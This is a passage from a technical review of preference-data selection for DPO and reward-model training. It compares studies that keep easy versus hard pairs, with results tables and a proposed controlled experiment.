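The closest thing to a replication comes from the developers of a rival method. Pang and colleagues trained models with Selective DPO in early 2026, using the held-out losses that Gao and colleagues had released, and compared them with DPO. They replaced the older GPT-4 judges with GPT-4.1. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both methods had much lower length-controlled win rates than in Gao and colleagues' comparison, although the raw win rates on Llama 3 were somewhat higher. The AlpacaEval 2 results were:

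| Model and data | DPO, length-controlled | Selective DPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | Selective DPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 9.37% | 8.85% | 16.77% | 30.43% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 5.14% | 3.91% | 4.72% | 5.47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, UltraFeedback | 2.38% | 3.12% | 3.60% | 5.59% |
| Llama 3 8B, Argilla dpo-mix-7k | 2.90% | 3.59% | 12.17% | 5.22% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO's data | 19.53% | 3.25% | 20.25% | 1.12% |

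Selective DPO nearly doubled Llama 3's raw win rate, but the gain disappeared after length correction. On Mistral, where Gao and colleagues had found their largest improvement, Selective DPO's length-controlled win rate was lower than DPO's. Its lead on Arena-Hard also shrank to less than two points for both models.

The last row probably reflects a failed training run, since a model that wins 1% of comparisons is hardly usable. Pang and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's. Selective DPO's length-controlled advantage over DPO still has no independent support, though their results do not refute the method.

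Other papers have borrowed the idea without testing it. *Learning More from Less* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues when selecting data to teach models to read charts. It pairs each chart with an altered copy, uses GPT-5-mini to rate how similar the two images look, and drops the most similar pairs as too hard. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which covers reading text from scanned documents, credits Gao and colleagues with a filter that removes pairs in which both responses are poor. Neither filter uses the loss of the model being trained.

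A more similar method is the simple filter that *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) compares with its own method on UltraFeedback. During training, the filter removes the 5% or 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins in each group of batches. This needs no separate scoring models, but the margins carry little information early in training.

### Hard prompts in self-play

Gao and colleagues' argument has more support when difficulty is measured differently. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied training in which the model writes both responses. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the model generated five answers, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. The researchers measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten sampled answers, treating prompts with lower averages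 as harder.

This measures the difficulty of the prompt, not of the pair. Its theoretical weakness is that reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which do not determine whether a score of 3 on one prompt means the same as a 3 on another. In practice the measure seems reasonable. On a sample of 800 prompts, it placed more than 85% in the same quarter of the difficulty range as GPT-4o did.

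Xiao and colleagues compared the hardest quarter of prompts with three random samples of the same size from the rest. For Tulu 3 8B, training on the hardest quarter gave a length-controlled win rate of 24.2%, against an average of 29.5% for the easier samples. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the figures were 26.0% and 28.6%. Both models did slightly better when trained on all the prompts except the hardest quarter than when trained on the full set.

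They then kept only the easiest 30% of prompts. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they included a random subset of the same size:

| Prompts used | Tulu 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Tulu 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4% | 38.8% | 29.2% | 21.2% |
| Random 30% | 33.5% | 34.1% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9% | 40.1% | 31.4% | 23.1% |

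The random subsets did worse than the full set, so a smaller dataset cannot explain the improvement. Xiao and colleagues chose 30% by testing several percentages on AlpacaEval 2, which probably inflates the results on that benchmark. The gains on Arena-Hard are smaller, at 1.3 and 1.9 points over the full set. Repeating the selection with two other reward models again produced higher length-controlled win rates on Tulu.

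One possible explanation is that the model's best answer to a hard prompt is still bad, so the chosen response is a poor example to learn from. Xiao and colleagues tried to fix this by choosing from 20 samples instead of five, and by taking chosen responses from the much larger Llama 3 70B Instruct. Both changes improved on ordinary training at most trivially, and one version with the larger model's answers cut the length-controlled win rate to 26.1%. They conclude that the model's capacity is the limit.

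Xiao and colleagues' own results complicate that conclusion. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, training on the hardest quarter of pairs worked almost as well as training on the easier ones (34.3% against 34.8%). They describe this model as more capable than Tulu, but both have 8 billion parameters and come from the same Llama 3.1 base, so the difference lies in their later training. If "capacity" means what a model has already learned, it can change during post-training, and a difficulty ranking made at one stage may soon be out of date.

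### Selecting by the policy's own margin

An earlier method also selects easy pairs using the model in training. In *SeRA*, Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2024) train in three rounds. The first uses every pair. Before each later round, they compute the implicit margin of every pair with the latest version of the policy and keep the 70% with the largest margins. They replace the rest with new pairs that the policy generates and ranks by its own implicit reward. The policy trained in each round becomes the reference model for the next.

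SeRA does not require separate scoring models, but by the second round the policy has already trained on every pair, so a large margin may partly reflect memorization. The method relies on neural networks' tendency to learn broad patterns before they memorize exceptions, which makes early margins more informative than late ones.

To isolate the effect of selection, Ko and colleagues tested a version without generated pairs on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The appropriate comparison is with iterative DPO, which also updates the reference model between rounds but keeps all the data. Discarding low-margin pairs raised the score modestly, from 63.0 to 65.4 on HH-RLHF and from 59.6 to 61.0 on a dataset of Reddit summaries.

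The full SeRA method helped small models most. With the total number of pairs held equal, its AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 5.1% on TinyLlama, compared with 3.2% for iterative DPO, and 6.0% on Pythia 2.8B, compared with 3.0%. The two methods were about level on Mistral 7B, where SeRA scored 19.5% and iterative DPO 19.7%. SeRA did better on Mistral only when Ko and colleagues also added far more generated pairs, which is a separate change from discarding hard ones.

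Ko and colleagues also found that training TinyLlama on large-margin pairs gave the weakest correlation between the implicit rewards of chosen responses and their lengths, out of the four selection methods they tried. Selective DPO, in contrast, drifted towards longer answers, though that finding concerns what the model writes rather than how it scores existing responses.

The three models' selections mostly overlapped. Their similarity implies that any two shared at least 91% of their pairs, whereas random selections of that size would share 70%. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that pairs difficult for one model tend to be difficult for others.

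### Training from easy to hard

If the hardest pairs do harm, leaving them until last instead of discarding them means the model finishes its training on the pairs that make it worse, as Gao and colleagues' sorted runs show.

Other tests of ordering have had mixed results. Xiao and colleagues found that training Tulu from easy prompts to hard ones gave a length-controlled win rate of 33.8%, slightly below the 34.4% for random order. In Ko and colleagues' comparisons, Curry-DPO, a curriculum method, did worse than iterative DPO on AlpacaEval with all three models, but better on UltraFeedback's test prompts with the two smaller ones. When Pang and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback by external gap, Llama 3 8B did better than with random order.

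Gao and colleagues describe a similar split in earlier work. Kim and Lee (2024) saw no clear benefit from sorting preference data by prompt length or by the model's attention scores. Curry-DPO reported gains the same year, but it also used several pairs per prompt and updated the reference model, so the gains may not have come from the ordering.

Pang and colleagues propose a third way to use hard pairs, called MixDPO. It applies DPO to pairs with a wide external gap, starting with the widest, and then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the 7,387 pairs with the narrowest gaps. Supervised fine-tuning ignores the rejected response, so a pair can be useful even if its two responses are equally good. It also raises the chosen response's probability directly, whereas DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are very similar.

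On Llama 3 8B, MixDPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO. After the same DPO stage, fine-tuning on the hard pairs also gave a higher length-controlled win rate than dropping them. But when Pang and colleagues raised the threshold gap from 0.5 to 1.0, which moved about 11,000 more pairs from DPO to supervised fine-tuning, the win rate fell to 6.5%, below ordinary DPO. Even with the better threshold, MixDPO scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard.

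## Why studies of easy and hard pairs reach opposite results

Gao and colleagues trained better models by dropping the harder half of a dataset, while Qi and colleagues got slightly better results from training on the hardest tenth than on a random tenth. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to settle such disagreements in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, a paper in the 2026 listings of the International Conference on Learning Representations.

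### Easy pairs under an oracle

Wibisono and colleagues define a pair's difficulty by the reward gap between its chosen and rejected responses, with a smaller gap meaning a harder pair. They assume access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treat as correct. They compare easy and hard pairs in reward-model training, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average.

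Easier pairs consistently led to better performance, particularly for smaller base models, and the advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. The conference listing has only an abstract, with no model names, dataset names or benchmark scores, so readers can't tell how large the advantage was.

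If the oracle also supplies the labels, as the set-up suggests, no pair in the noise-free runs has a reversed label, so any advantage of easy pairs in those runs cannot come from more reliable labels. It may still come from the quality of their chosen responses, because a wide gap often means a good answer paired with a poor one, while a narrow gap may separate two mediocre answers.

This difficulty is a gap measured outside the model being trained, so it is the same for every model. The study shows that pairs an ideal judge can easily separate make good training data, but it does not directly show which pairs are hard for the model being trained.

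*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025), a GRPO study, did measure difficulty for the model being trained, and it reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated how hard each problem was by sampling several answers from the base model. On reasoning tasks, training on the hardest examples produced the largest gains, up to 47%, and training on the easiest produced the smallest. This fits how GRPO works, because it learns from differences in reward between answers to the same problem, and there are none when the model always solves it. The result may not carry over to DPO, which always has two different responses to compare.

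### The case for wide differences

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, offer a mathematical reason to prefer easy pairs. They start from the Bradley–Terry model. Let d be the difference between the two responses' rewards and p = σ(d) the probability that a rater prefers the first response. If many raters voted on the pair, a share p of them would choose the first response and the rest would choose the second, so the loss should be

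expected loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

Most datasets record only one vote, and training treats it as unanimous:

actual loss = −log σ(d)

The two differ by (1 − p) · d. Collecting enough votes to estimate p would remove the error, but Lin, Lu and colleagues calculate that this takes 28 to 97 votes per pair when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the confidence required. They propose to choose better pairs instead. Squaring the error and averaging over the dataset gives their main formula:

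mean squared error = [ Var(p) + (1 − E(p))² ] · E(d²)

The first factor shrinks when p is high on average and varies little between pairs. Lin, Lu and colleagues conclude that a dataset with large, consistent differences is better for training. They make the same argument for DPO by replacing the reward with the implicit reward.

The conclusion overlooks the second factor, which grows with the difference. If every pair had the same difference d, the formula would give these values:

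| Difference d | First factor | Second factor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.036 |
| 1.28 | 0.047 | 1.64 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 4 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 16 | 0.005 |

The error is zero for a perfect tie, peaks at a difference of about 1.28 and then declines. It is small for very large differences, but also for near-ties, which the method discards. The formula treats the two factors as unrelated, although both depend on d. It also assumes that the labelled winner is always the likelier one, so it leaves out reversed labels, which are perhaps the best practical reason to filter pairs.

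Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, argue instead for labelling pairs with moderate reward differences, because those comparisons are the most informative. They are choosing which pairs to label, so they consider how much a new vote will reveal, whereas Lin, Lu and colleagues consider how much an existing vote distorts the loss.

### What the filter did in practice

The experiments support Lin, Lu and colleagues' method better than the derivation does. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, scored each pair by the absolute difference between its two rewards, and kept between 40% and 90% of the pairs from the high end. A new reward model trained on these pairs then guided reinforcement learning. For DPO, they ranked the pairs by the absolute implicit margin of a DPO model trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 judged how often each final model's answer beat the chosen response in the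 test data. These are the best results for each method, with the share of pairs kept in brackets:

| Trained model | Full dataset | Random pairs | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B, reinforcement learning | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
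| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

The filter did best in all four rows, beating the full dataset by 5 to 11 points. The DPO row compares a filtered 60% of the data with a random 90%, so the sizes differ. That row also gives a rough idea of the noise, since removing a random tenth of the pairs should barely matter, but the win rate fell by 4.6 points even in the best random run. Choosing the best of several shares after seeing the results also favors the filter over the full dataset, which had only one result.

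Stricter filtering raised the confidence of Llama 2 reward models, measured as their average predicted probability of being right, but their accuracy on test pairs stayed about the same as that of models trained on random subsets.

Lin, Lu and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time on the 20% of pairs with the smallest differences, and 83% of the time on the 20% with the largest. At least on this dataset, a small difference is a sign that the label is unreliable.

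### How the designs compare

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) also got good results from a small subset of easy pairs. In *Less is More*, they combined implicit margins with external gaps and kept the 10% of UltraFeedback with the highest combined scores. Training on this subset instead of the full dataset raised AlpacaEval 2 results by 3 to 8 points across several Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

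The table covers the main DPO experiment in each study.

| | Gao and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Lin, Lu and colleagues | Deng, Zhong and colleagues | Wibisono and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of difficulty | Held-out loss | Signed implicit margin | Absolute implicit margin | Implicit margin and external gap | External gap |
| Scoring model | Copies of the trained model, each trained on half the data | A model aligned by other developers | A model trained on the same dataset | A small model trained on a sample of the data, plus a reward model | Oracle reward model |
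| Pairs kept | Lowest-loss 50% | Lowest-margin 10% | Largest-margin 60% | Highest-scoring 10% | Widest-gap 20%, among other subsets |
| Trained model | Four models, 7B to 9B | Tulu 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama, Mistral and Qwen models | Not stated |
| Dataset | UltraFeedback | SHP, Skywork, UltraFeedback, RLHFlow | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback and variants | Not stated |
| Random subset of equal size | No | Yes | Run, but best results differ in size | Not stated | Not stated |
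| Evaluation | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 win rate against the chosen response | AlpacaEval 2 | Not stated |

Only Qi and colleagues favour hard pairs. They also kept few pairs, ranked them with a model other than the one being trained and, unlike Gao and colleagues, compared the result with a random subset of the same size. Any of these choices could explain why their result differs.

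### Margins, gaps and signs

Some of the conflict arises because the studies use different measures of difficulty. Deng, Zhong and colleagues plotted implicit margins against external gaps on UltraFeedback and found only a weak correlation. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had external gaps of every size, including strongly negative ones, where the external reward model preferred the rejected response.

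Advice to prefer large external gaps is compatible with advice to prefer small implicit margins, because a pair can have both. In such a pair, the judge rates one response clearly better and the model has yet to learn that preference. The two criteria can still disagree on other pairs. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) gives an example of a pair with a large external gap and a large implicit margin, which a developer would keep under the first criterion but drop under the second.

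Pang and colleagues isolated the external gap reasonably well. They grouped pairs by the gap between the two responses' ratings, drew 5,000 pairs at random from each group, and trained on each sample with ordinary DPO. Wider gaps led to higher win rates, both raw and length-controlled. Because the samples were the same size, the amount of data cannot explain the difference. However, the experiment gives no evidence about implicit margins, and the chosen responses in the wide-gap sample may also have been better.

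The distinction cannot explain why Gao and colleagues disagree with Qi and colleagues. Both groups rank pairs by implicit margin, but they keep opposite ends of the ranking. Lin, Lu and colleagues do not clearly support either group, because they ignore the margin's sign. Suppose three pairs have margins of −4, 0 and 4 under the same scoring model. Qi and colleagues would select the pair at −4 first, but Gao and colleagues would discard it first. Lin, Lu and colleagues would keep the pairs at −4 and 4 and discard the one at 0.

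Two studies that appear to use the same Anthropic data got opposite results, which may be because only one took the sign of the difference into account. Lin, Lu and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest absolute differences, and their reward models scored below 50%, worse than guessing. Qi and colleagues kept the pairs with the lowest signed margins, and their reward model beat one trained on random pairs. The two selections could contain quite different pairs, since the first consists of near-ties and the second probably includes many misranked pairs.

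The scoring model's training may also matter. Lin, Lu and colleagues scored pairs with a model that had trained on them. If a pair's label is reversed, the rest of the data pushes its difference one way and its own label pushes it back, which can leave the difference near zero. A small difference may therefore hide a wrong label, whereas a model that hadn't trained on the pair would have clearly preferred the response labeled as worse. Separating the effect of this training from the effect of using signed or absolute margins would require ranking the same pairs both ways with a single held-out scoring model.

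### A tenth of the data or half

Gao and colleagues compared training on the easy half of a dataset with training on all of it, while Qi and colleagues' clearest comparison was between the hardest tenth and a random tenth. Both selections could improve on their baselines. Large gradients from hard pairs may help a model that trains on 6,000 pairs, since it has little time to drift from its starting point, but over 60,000 pairs they may move it too far from that point.

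Selecting only a small share of the pairs could also favour hard ones because the easiest are repetitive. With 10% of the data, Qi and colleagues' version of Selective DPO slightly beat random selection for reward models, but did not beat it on length-controlled win rate in the DPO experiments. Lin, Lu and colleagues saw a similar problem at larger shares. Their results on HH-RLHF were generally best with 50% to 60% of the pairs and worse with fewer, which they attribute to the reward model learning too simple a preference.

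However, Deng, Zhong and colleagues reported gains from easy pairs while keeping only a tenth of the data, so keeping that little does not by itself make easy pairs fail. Their rule ranks a pair low if either its implicit margin or its external gap is small, so it may avoid some of the trivial pairs that a high implicit margin alone would pick. Even so, the difference between keeping 10% and keeping 50% is a poor explanation for the whole conflict.

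Researchers have varied the share of pairs selected, but the question remains open. Qi and colleagues varied the share only for the hardest pairs, with reward models, and Gao and colleagues only for the easiest pairs, with DPO. A proper test would compare the hardest and easiest pairs at each share, using the same scores and training the same model.

### What the scoring model has already learned

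A low margin means different things in the two studies. Gao and colleagues scored pairs with models trained on other pairs from the same dataset, so a misranked pair conflicts with the rest of that dataset. Qi and colleagues used an existing model that had already been through its own preference training, so a pair it misranks may conflict with that earlier training but agree with most of the dataset the pair came from.

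Suppose the borrowed model learned to prefer elaborate answers, but the preferred answers in the new dataset are mostly short. The borrowed model will give many typical pairs low margins, so they will count as hard. Selecting them could still train the target model consistently toward short answers. A scoring model trained on the new dataset would rate the same pairs as easy. One study could therefore recommend hard pairs and the other easy pairs, and both could be right for their own scoring models because the two rules select many of the same pairs.

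The available tests vary the scoring model's size, family or developer, but none compares a model trained on the dataset being ranked with one trained on other data. Deng, Zhong and colleagues found that implicit margins from Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' results for different sizes. Qi and colleagues saw little change when they replaced their scoring model with two others, but they had not trained any of the three themselves. To isolate the effect of the training data, a developer could train two scoring models from the same checkpoint, one on half of UltraFeedback and the other on an unrelated dataset, and then use each to select pairs from the other half of UltraFeedback.

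Model size is a less promising explanation. Gao and colleagues argue that small models lack the capacity for hard pairs, and Wibisono and colleagues also found that easy pairs had the largest advantage in smaller base models. But if model size explained the conflict, Qi and colleagues' smallest models should have had the most trouble with hard pairs. Their 2-billion-parameter reward models did better when trained on the hardest tenth of pairs than on a random tenth for every dataset they tried, and the lead was generally larger than for their 8-billion-parameter DPO models.

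### Noisy labels and long answers

In a noisy dataset, the hardest pairs will include a larger share of wrong labels, so a selection rule that helps on clean data may fail on noisy data. Gao and colleagues found that training on hard pairs reduced performance more on UltraFeedback than on the cleaner Argilla collection. This suggests that noise contributes, but the datasets also differ in size and source, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

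Wibisono and colleagues tested the effect of noise more directly by keeping the oracle and adding noise to the reward estimates. Easy pairs did better with and without the noise, which suggests that their advantage does not require noise and that noise does not reverse it. But this result applies to external gaps. An equivalent test for implicit margins would reverse a known share of labels in a clean dataset and repeat the selection at several noise levels.

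Differences between datasets cannot fully explain the opposite results, because Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both used UltraFeedback. Their results on that dataset also conflict less than their recommendations do. After length correction, Qi and colleagues found that training on the hardest tenth of the pairs only tied with training on the full dataset and barely beat training on a random tenth, which is weak evidence for choosing hard pairs.

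Response length affects how large the reported gains look. The abstract of Gao and colleagues' paper reports an improvement of 9% to 16%, which matches Selective DPO's leads over DPO in raw win rate on Llama 3 and Mistral. Those leads shrink by about 30% after correcting for length. Gao and colleagues did not correct for length in their experiments on the order of training pairs, and neither did Lin, Lu and colleagues in their GPT-4 win rates.

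A preference for long answers probably inflates both results rather than explaining why they point in opposite directions. It could reverse a comparison if only one selection rule made models wordier, but both rules seem to have encouraged longer answers, and both kept some advantage after length correction in their developers' own tests. Qi and colleagues' test with the longest 10% of pairs partly separates length from difficulty, but only for reward models. A stricter test would group pairs by length first, then select the easy and hard pairs within each group.

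### The missing experiment

None of the studies in the table crosses all these choices. A better experiment would fix one fine-tuned model of about 8 billion parameters, one dataset such as UltraFeedback and one set of training settings. It would rank every pair in five ways:

- by signed implicit margin, using scoring models trained on the other half of the dataset
- by the absolute value of that margin
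- by the signed margin of a borrowed scoring model
- by the absolute value of the borrowed model's margin
- by external gap.

For each ranking, the researchers would train separate models on the top 10%, bottom 10%, top 50% and bottom 50% of pairs. A random subset of each size, trained for the same number of updates, would serve as a control. With one run on the full data, that makes 23 runs, or 115 with five seeds. The evaluation should include length-controlled win rates and a mathematics test, since filtering can damage skills that chat benchmarks don't measure.

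The 115 training runs would take only about 25 hours on eight H100 processors, assuming the speed that Pang and colleagues reported and training time proportional to the number of pairs. The scoring models would take another two hours. Generating and judging the answers would add to this, since AlpacaEval 2 alone would require about 93,000 comparisons. If the main comparison showed an effect, further versions could match response lengths or deliberately reverse labels.

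If the lowest-margin tenth beat a random tenth only when the borrowed model ranked the pairs, the scoring model's training data would probably explain the conflict. If the lowest-margin tenth won with both kinds of scoring model, but the lowest-margin half lost to a random half, the amount of data would be a better explanation. Variation between seeds might also account for most of the conflict, because Qi and colleagues' method beat random selection by only about a point of length-controlled win rate in each DPO comparison, and repeated runs of the same method could easily differ by that much.

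## Whether pairs of middling difficulty are best

If studies disagree about whether to keep easy or hard pairs, one compromise is to drop both and keep the pairs in between. The argument is that easy pairs produce small gradients, while the hardest are mislabelled or beyond the model's ability, so a plot of usefulness against difficulty should look like an inverted U.

### When usefulness would peak in the middle

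A small calculation shows what the argument assumes. Suppose that a correct label moves the model in the right direction by the gradient factor σ(−m), and a wrong label moves it equally far in the wrong direction. If a share q of the labels at a given margin is correct, the average benefit is σ(−m) · (2q − 1). With invented values of q:

| Implicit margin | Gradient factor | Share of correct labels | Average benefit |
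|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 30% | −0.39 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 50% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 95% | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 99% | 0.018 |

The benefit peaks near a margin of zero. But if every label were correct, the benefit would equal the gradient factor, and the hardest pairs would be the most useful. They would also be the most useful if 10% of labels were wrong at every margin. Pairs of middling difficulty are therefore best only if labels become unreliable fast enough, as pairs get harder, to outweigh the larger gradients.

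*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimates a pair's usefulness more directly, with an influence function that approximates how training on the pair would change the loss on a validation set. For DPO, the estimate depends on the gradient factor and on how closely the pair's gradient aligns with those of the validation pairs. The margin determines only the factor, so two equally difficult pairs can have opposite effects on the model.

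### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that examples of middling difficulty are useful predates DPO. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained text classifiers for several epochs and, after each epoch, recorded the probability that the model gave each example's correct label. They called an example's average probability its confidence and the standard deviation its variability. As *SOI Matters* (2025) summarizes the method, easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous examples have high variability.

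If a model gives an example's correct label probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 over four epochs, the example has a confidence (the mean) of about 0.53 and a variability (the standard deviation) of 0.24, so it is ambiguous. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that training on the most ambiguous third of a dataset could match or beat training on all of it when they tested the classifier on other datasets. But when they kept only a small share of the data, the model also needed some easy examples to learn at all. Many hard-to-learn examples appeared to be mislabelled.

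"Ambiguous" here means having high variability across epochs, not being close to 50/50. An example that stays at 0.5 in every epoch has middling confidence but no variability. Selecting pairs whose margin is near zero under one scoring model is therefore a different rule, because a single score doesn't show how much the margin fluctuates.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) proposed a method called RHO-loss, which uses two losses for each example. One is the current model's loss. The other comes from a separate model trained on held-out data, and it estimates how much loss would remain after the current model had learned everything it could. Subtracting the second from the first gives the reducible loss, and the method trains on the examples where this is largest. With invented losses for three preference pairs:

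| Pair | Current loss | Loss of the held-out model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 2.10 | 2.20 | −0.10 |
| Already learned | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Picking the pair with the highest current loss would select the mislabelled one. Picking the pair with the lowest held-out loss, as Gao and colleagues do in Selective DPO, would select the one the model has already learned. Only picking by the difference between the two losses would select the learnable pair.

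At the start of DPO, RHO-loss and Selective DPO rank pairs in the same order, from easy to hard. Every pair then has a current loss of 0.693, so its reducible loss is 0.693 minus its held-out loss, and the pairs with the lowest held-out loss rank first. The rankings diverge as training proceeds, because RHO-loss moves pairs down the list once the model has learned them. This is a reason to start with easy pairs, but not to keep training on them.

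In the third version, the best difficulty depends on how much data is available. In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analysed a simple classifier that learns a boundary from examples labelled by another classifier, and counted examples near the boundary as hard. When data is scarce, keeping the easy examples works better because they show roughly where the boundary lies. As data becomes plentiful, easy examples add little new information, and it is better to keep the hard ones, which locate the boundary more precisely. Experiments on image classification showed a similar switch. The theory assumes correct labels, so it does not cover examples that are hard because they are mislabelled.

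If this result carried over to preference data, hard pairs should help most in large datasets. The DPO results of Qi and colleagues are consistent with this. Their hardest tenth of pairs beat a random tenth by slightly more on the two biggest datasets than on the two smaller ones. But these differences are well within the noise, and their reward models show no such pattern. A proper test would therefore have to vary the size of a single dataset.

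### Tests on preference pairs

Some results that look like an inverted U don't show that pairs of middling difficulty are best. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves peak when a model has trained on the easiest 64% to 81% of the pairs. The training set includes the easiest pairs at every point on those curves, so the curves suggest that the hardest pairs do harm, but not that the easiest are useless. Qi and colleagues' best share of 10–15% always includes the hardest pairs, so it doesn't show that the hardest pairs do harm.

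A test of whether pairs of middling difficulty are best has to include a group that leaves out both the easiest and the hardest pairs. It would rank pairs by their difficulty for the model being trained, then compare low, middle and high groups of equal size, along with a random sample.

A 2025 experiment by Deng, Zhong and colleagues comes close to testing whether pairs of middling difficulty are best. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with DPO on subsets of 2,000 pairs. They scored the pairs with the same 3B model after a short DPO run on 2,000 random pairs. They discarded extreme outliers and took the pairs with the most positive and the most negative implicit margins. For the middle band, they sampled at random from pairs whose margin, before multiplying by β, was between −1 and 1.

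They also grouped pairs by instruction-following difficulty (IFD), a measure that compares how predictable a response is with and without its prompt. The IFD margin is the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. GPT-4 judged the trained models on Reddit summaries (TL;DR), on chatbot replies from HH-RLHF and, for models trained on UltraFeedback, on the original AlpacaEval. The win rates were:

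| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| IFD margin, most positive | 1.8% | 11.3% | 72.1% |
| IFD margin, near zero | 41.3% | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| IFD margin, most negative | 55.3% | 64.5% | 54.5% |
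| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with implicit margins near zero beat both extremes only on TL;DR, and they never beat random pairs. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the easiest pairs were clearly best. The near-zero pairs trailed random pairs by amounts within the noise on TL;DR and HH-RLHF, where the test sets had only 400 prompts, but the gap of nearly six points on UltraFeedback is less likely to be noise.

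The IFD results are better evidence for a middle band. Pairs with scores near zero beat those at both extremes on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, but they clearly beat random pairs only on HH-RLHF. The sign of the score depends on which response the prompt makes more predictable, which is not the same as how hard the pair is. The extremes may simply contain odd pairs, such as ones where one response has little to do with the prompt.

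The training curves also contradict part of the argument for pairs of middling difficulty. The loss fell quickly on both the most positive and the most negative implicit-margin pairs and stayed highest on the near-zero ones, so the middle pairs are the hardest when difficulty is measured by speed of learning. The model learned the most negative pairs readily but became much worse. Such pairs conflict with the majority in an ordinary dataset, but they mostly agree with one another in a subset of their own.

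These bands are narrow, each holding 2% to 3% of its dataset, so usefulness could still peak between zero and the largest margins. The scoring model had also trained on 2,000 of the pairs, and some of these may be in the top band because the model had memorized them. A stronger test would divide the whole ranking into five or ten bands and score only pairs the model had not trained on.

Other comparisons of difficulty bands use measures that do not depend on the model's implicit reward, and most also favour the easier bands. When Pang and colleagues grouped pairs by external gap, training on the widest-gap pairs gave the lowest training loss, the largest implicit margins and the best win rates. Xiao and colleagues split prompts into four groups by difficulty, trained a separate DPO model on each, and found that performance rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest.

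*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found a limit to this trend. It compared ways of building pairs from many scored responses to each prompt. In most cases the best pairs had a chosen response about two standard deviations above the average reward and a rejected one about two below, which beat pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Pairs with small gaps did poorly. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, choosing a response two standard deviations above the average and rejecting one that was one above gave a length-controlled win rate of only 34.6%. The widest reward gaps did worse than moderately wide ones, perhaps because the lowest-scoring response is often broken in some obvious way. That would not make the pair too easy in the sense of having a large implicit margin.

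### Measuring how far a pair has left to go

A single difficulty ranking cannot separate a pair that is hard because its label is wrong from one that the model has yet to learn. Adding the external gap as a second measure might. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, a 2025 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Huang, Wu and colleagues score each pair by its "alignment potential", the amount by which the model's implicit margin falls short of the external gap:

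M_AP = | r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) | − | r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) |

Here r is a reward model's score and r̂ is the implicit reward. The formula follows from the derivation of DPO. If training reached its exact optimum for a given reward, the implicit margin on every pair would equal the difference in reward, so the margin's shortfall from that difference measures how much the model still has to change.

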